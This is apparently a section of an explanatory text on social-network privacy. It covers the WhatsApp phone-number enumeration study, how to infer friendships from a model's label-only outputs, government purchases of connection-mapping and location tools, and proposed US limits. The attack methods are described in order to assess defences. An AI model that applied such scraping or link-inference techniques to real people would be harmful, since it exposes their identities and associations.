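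### Looking up everyone on WhatsApp

Private lists do little good if an outsider can collect the accounts themselves in bulk. WhatsApp tells new users which of their phone contacts already have accounts, so its servers have to accept lookups of phone numbers. In *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp*, Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues (2025) tested how many lookups the servers would accept. They generated 63 billion plausible mobile numbers for 245 countries and submitted them from one university server using five accounts. They checked more than 100 million numbers an hour, fast enough to check the full list in less than four weeks. WhatsApp did not stop them, and they found about 3.5 billion accounts.

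The researchers could also get encryption keys for each account and, where the user had left them public, a profile picture and a short text. This information supplies the names and faces that an attacker needs to match one graph with another, though it doesn't show who knows whom. A phone number makes it easy to join records from different services. For some people the existence of an account is itself dangerous, because WhatsApp is banned in China, Myanmar and North Korea, where the researchers found active numbers. The data also stays useful for years. About half of the numbers from a scrape of Facebook six years earlier were still active on WhatsApp.

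In September 2024, the researchers warned Meta, WhatsApp's owner, about weak limits. Meta closed a later report as "not applicable" and began to work with the researchers only days before they planned to publish. By early October 2025, the researchers had confirmed that a fix was working.

WhatsApp now estimates how many different accounts each user has ever looked up, and caps that number. A limit on total queries would treat a heavy user and a scraper alike. Someone whose phone checks the same 500 contacts every day makes 182,500 queries a year about only 500 people, while a scraper could use as many queries to look up 182,500 people. WhatsApp hasn't published the cap. If it were 10,000, an attacker would need 6.3 million accounts to test all 63 billion possible phone numbers. The count is deliberately approximate, so WhatsApp doesn't have to keep a list of whom each user looked up.

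WhatsApp fairly described the harvested data as basic information that people had made available to "everyone", collected in a way that "exceeded our intended limits". It now limits how many public photos one user can fetch, whatever the owners' settings. This cap is necessary because a person who lets anyone see their photo has not agreed to be included in a catalogue of 3.5 billion accounts.

A cap on phone number lookups does not stop someone from checking a single number, such as a former partner's. It also does not restrict the company, which can still work out a social graph from who messages whom, even though it cannot read the messages.

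### Labels without scores

A company that sells predictions can limit its answers as well as the queries it accepts. The strictest version returns only a label, such as "interested in politics", and withholds the prediction scores. This should stop an observer from identifying friends by comparing scores, since thousands of people share each label.

Returning only labels does less against an observer who can change someone's data. In the earlier example, Ana and her friend Ben both score 0.5, the average of her value of 1 and his of 0. If the company returns "interested" for scores of at least 0.55, Ana's label is "not interested". When the observer raises Ben's value from 0 to 0.2, her score reaches 0.6 and her label changes, which shows that she is linked to Ben. An observer who doesn't know the threshold can try larger and larger changes. Like the attack based on scores, this one works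 best on people with few friends.

Returning only labels was also not an effective defence in the link-stealing tests by Wu, He and colleagues. Nor can it hide a trait that the model is built to predict, such as an interest in politics. Rounding or withholding scores has little downside, so it is worth doing, but it doesn't replace limits on who can use the model.

### Researchers inside the platform

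These limits also shut out researchers who study platforms in the public interest. The Facebook URLs dataset, for instance, left out friendships. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (2022) instead gives a few researchers much closer access to data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Under the article, researchers who meet basic conditions can get data that is already public on the platform. For data that isn't public, a researcher applies to a national regulator, which can require the platform to provide it. The detailed rules, in effect since October 2025, list users' relationship networks among the data researchers may request.

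To qualify for the second route, researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds them and show that they can keep the data secure. They may use the data only to study systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health, or what platforms do about those risks. They must publish their results free of charge, and the regulator can end their access if they stop meeting the conditions. A platform can ask for changes to a request if granting it would endanger the platform's security or trade secrets.

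Aleksandr Kogan, the academic who passed Facebook data to Cambridge Analytica, would have failed the test of commercial independence. But rules about purpose work only if researchers follow them, so the technical conditions matter more. A regulator can require researchers to work on a secure system and take away only their results. These safeguards limit who sees the data and what leaves the system, but they do not make the data anonymous. A researcher with an account on the platform might still recognise friends by the pattern of their connections, and the people in the graph will usually not know that anyone is studying it.

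### When governments buy the map

US immigration authorities have bought tools that map people's connections across many sites at once, such as ShadowDragon's SocialNet. *Statement of Work for ShadowDragon SocialNet through Maltego* (2023), which Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) released under a freedom of information request, describes a service that "maps social media connections to uncover aliases, associates". ICE asked for 100 licences with at least 250 queries a day each, or at least 25,000 queries a day in total. If a target and each of their friends had 144 friends, and no two lists overlapped, that would be enough to look up everyone within two steps of the target in a day.

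In 2020 ICE counted more than 60 sites that ShadowDragon's SocialNet tool could search. 404 Media's *The 200+ Sites an ICE Surveillance Contractor is Monitoring* published a leaked list of over 200 in March 2025. A demonstration video shows Venmo among the sources, according to 404 Media's *Inside ShadowDragon, The Tool That Lets ICE Monitor Pregnancy Tracking Sites*, so data exposed by a payment app's default setting can end up in an immigration investigation. A ShadowDragon executive said that when a site change blocks collection, the company may restore it within days for WhatsApp and weeks for Facebook.

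ICE bought a second pair of tools, Tangles and Webloc, from Penlink in September 2025 for about $2 million. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE acquires cellphone location data and social media monitoring tools* (2026) explains that Tangles monitors social media accounts and tries to identify faces, while Webloc shows which phones were in a given place and where else they went. Location records also reveal connections between people, since two phones that spend every night at one address probably belong to people who live together.

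In its defence, the agency says that its analysts use public information to find criminals, and that SocialNet does in minutes what would take hours or days by hand. ShadowDragon's founder, Daniel Clemens, says that the tool only gathers the data and that customers decide what it means. Webloc uses commercial location data, which is not public in any ordinary sense. An internal ICE analysis concluded that the agency needs no warrant to search such data, according to 404 Media's *Inside ICE's Tool to Monitor Phones in Entire Neighborhoods*.

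Much of this is ordinary police work. Detectives have always talked to a fugitive's relatives, and a sister's public post may show where he is staying. Critics object that the search now extends to people the agency has no reason to suspect. NextShark's *ICE plans round-the-clock social media surveillance of immigrants, activists* reports that draft ICE planning documents would let contractors examine a target's family members, coworkers and other connections to help find the target, and notes that this could draw in people with no enforcement history. Jeramie Scott of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, told 404 Media that such collection "creates a chilling effect on online activities". ShadowDragon has marketed its tools for monitoring protests, where the connections are political.

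The objection is essentially about guilt by association. Homophily explains both why agencies find associates useful and why it is unfair to suspect them. Suppose 1% of people are of legitimate interest to an agency, and friends of a target are ten times as likely to be. Among a target's 144 friends, about 14 are of interest and 130 are not. A friend list can therefore help an agency find leads, but being on the list is a bad reason to act against someone. A rule could let agencies use friend lists to find leads while forbidding them to act against people for being listed, but none of the purchase records described here contains such a rule.

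### Bills to stop the purchases

The Brennan Center's *Congress Must Close the Data Broker Loophole* (2026) explains that a 1986 US law bars phone and internet companies from selling sensitive customer data to government agencies, but not from selling it to brokers, who can resell it to those agencies. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court held in *Chatrie* that police carry out a search when they get even a few hours of a phone user's location data from a technology company. The ruling does not stop agencies from buying similar data.

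In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a ban on such purchases, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, but it did not become law. At least two bills in the current Congress would revive the ban. The *Protect Liberty and End Warrantless Surveillance Act of 2026* went to committee in March 2026 (BillTrack50, 2026), and the other bill is *H.R. 7901* (U.S. Congress, 2026). Reformers hoped to attach a ban to the renewal of Section 702, a foreign surveillance power, but Congress let that power lapse on 12 June (Michigan Public, 2026). In August EPIC (2026) was still urging Congress to close the loophole.

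H.R. 7901 would forbid federal law enforcement agencies to buy personal data about people in the United States, and would keep illegally bought data out of court. An exception covers data that the person voluntarily made public, if the seller swears to this under penalty of perjury. The exception does not cover location data, so the bill would bar purchases of tools like Webloc but would probably still let agencies buy much of what SocialNet provides.

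The bill's exception for voluntarily published information is hard to apply to friend lists. If Ana's list is public and Ben's is hidden, her list still reveals their link, and the bill does not settle whether Ben has "voluntarily" published it. It is also unclear whether leaving a default setting unchanged counts as voluntary. The bill bans only purchases, so an agency could still read public lists itself. State and local police could keep buying the data if they reported it every year.

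### Which measure stops which inference

The table compares these limits with removing names and with the two noise-based guarantees. It covers only outside observers, because a platform that keeps the original data can still make all of these inferences itself.

| Measure | Identity | Traits | Links | Membership in training data | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing names | Hinders: the pattern of links can still single people out | Hinders: the observer usually has to find the person first | Hinders: links join numbers until someone matches them to names | Hinders: the observer has to recognise the person in the data | Untouched: the graph keeps its shape |
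| Private friend lists by default | Hinders: fewer named graphs to match against | Hinders: strangers see fewer friends to guess from | Hinders: a friend may still publish the link | Untouched: the test uses a model's answers | Hinders: only the lists that people open are visible |
| Cap on accounts looked up | Hinders: a named graph takes longer to collect | Hinders mass profiling, but not a guess about one person | Hinders: one person's public list is still within the cap | Untouched: testing one person takes few queries | Hinders: a census needs many accounts |
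| Labels without scores | Untouched: matching graphs needs no model | Untouched: the label may be the trait | Hinders: a change to one person can still flip a friend's label | Hinders: it hides the model's confidence | Untouched: anyone can count labels |
| Link-level noise | Hinders: matching tolerates some wrong links | Hinders: profiles still give traits away | Prevents near-certainty at a low epsilon, unless other friendships carry traces | Untouched: the person's own record has no protection | Untouched: large totals stay accurate |
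| Person-level noise | Prevents at a low epsilon: no result depends much on one person | Hinders: the general pattern still applies to them | Prevents at a low epsilon: it hides all of a person's links together | Prevents at a low epsilon: this is what it guarantees | Untouched: it is designed to preserve general patterns |
| Vetted researcher access | Hinders: few people see the data, but they may recognise friends | Hinders: researchers may study only approved questions | Hinders: the links are visible, but only to those approved | Hinders: outsiders cannot query the data | Untouched: group patterns are the purpose |
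| Ban on government purchases | Hinders: agencies lose brokers' files to match against | Hinders: public profiles remain available | Hinders: it blocks location data, but not public friend lists | Untouched: the test needs a model, not a broker's file | Hinders: agencies cannot buy a neighbourhood's movements |
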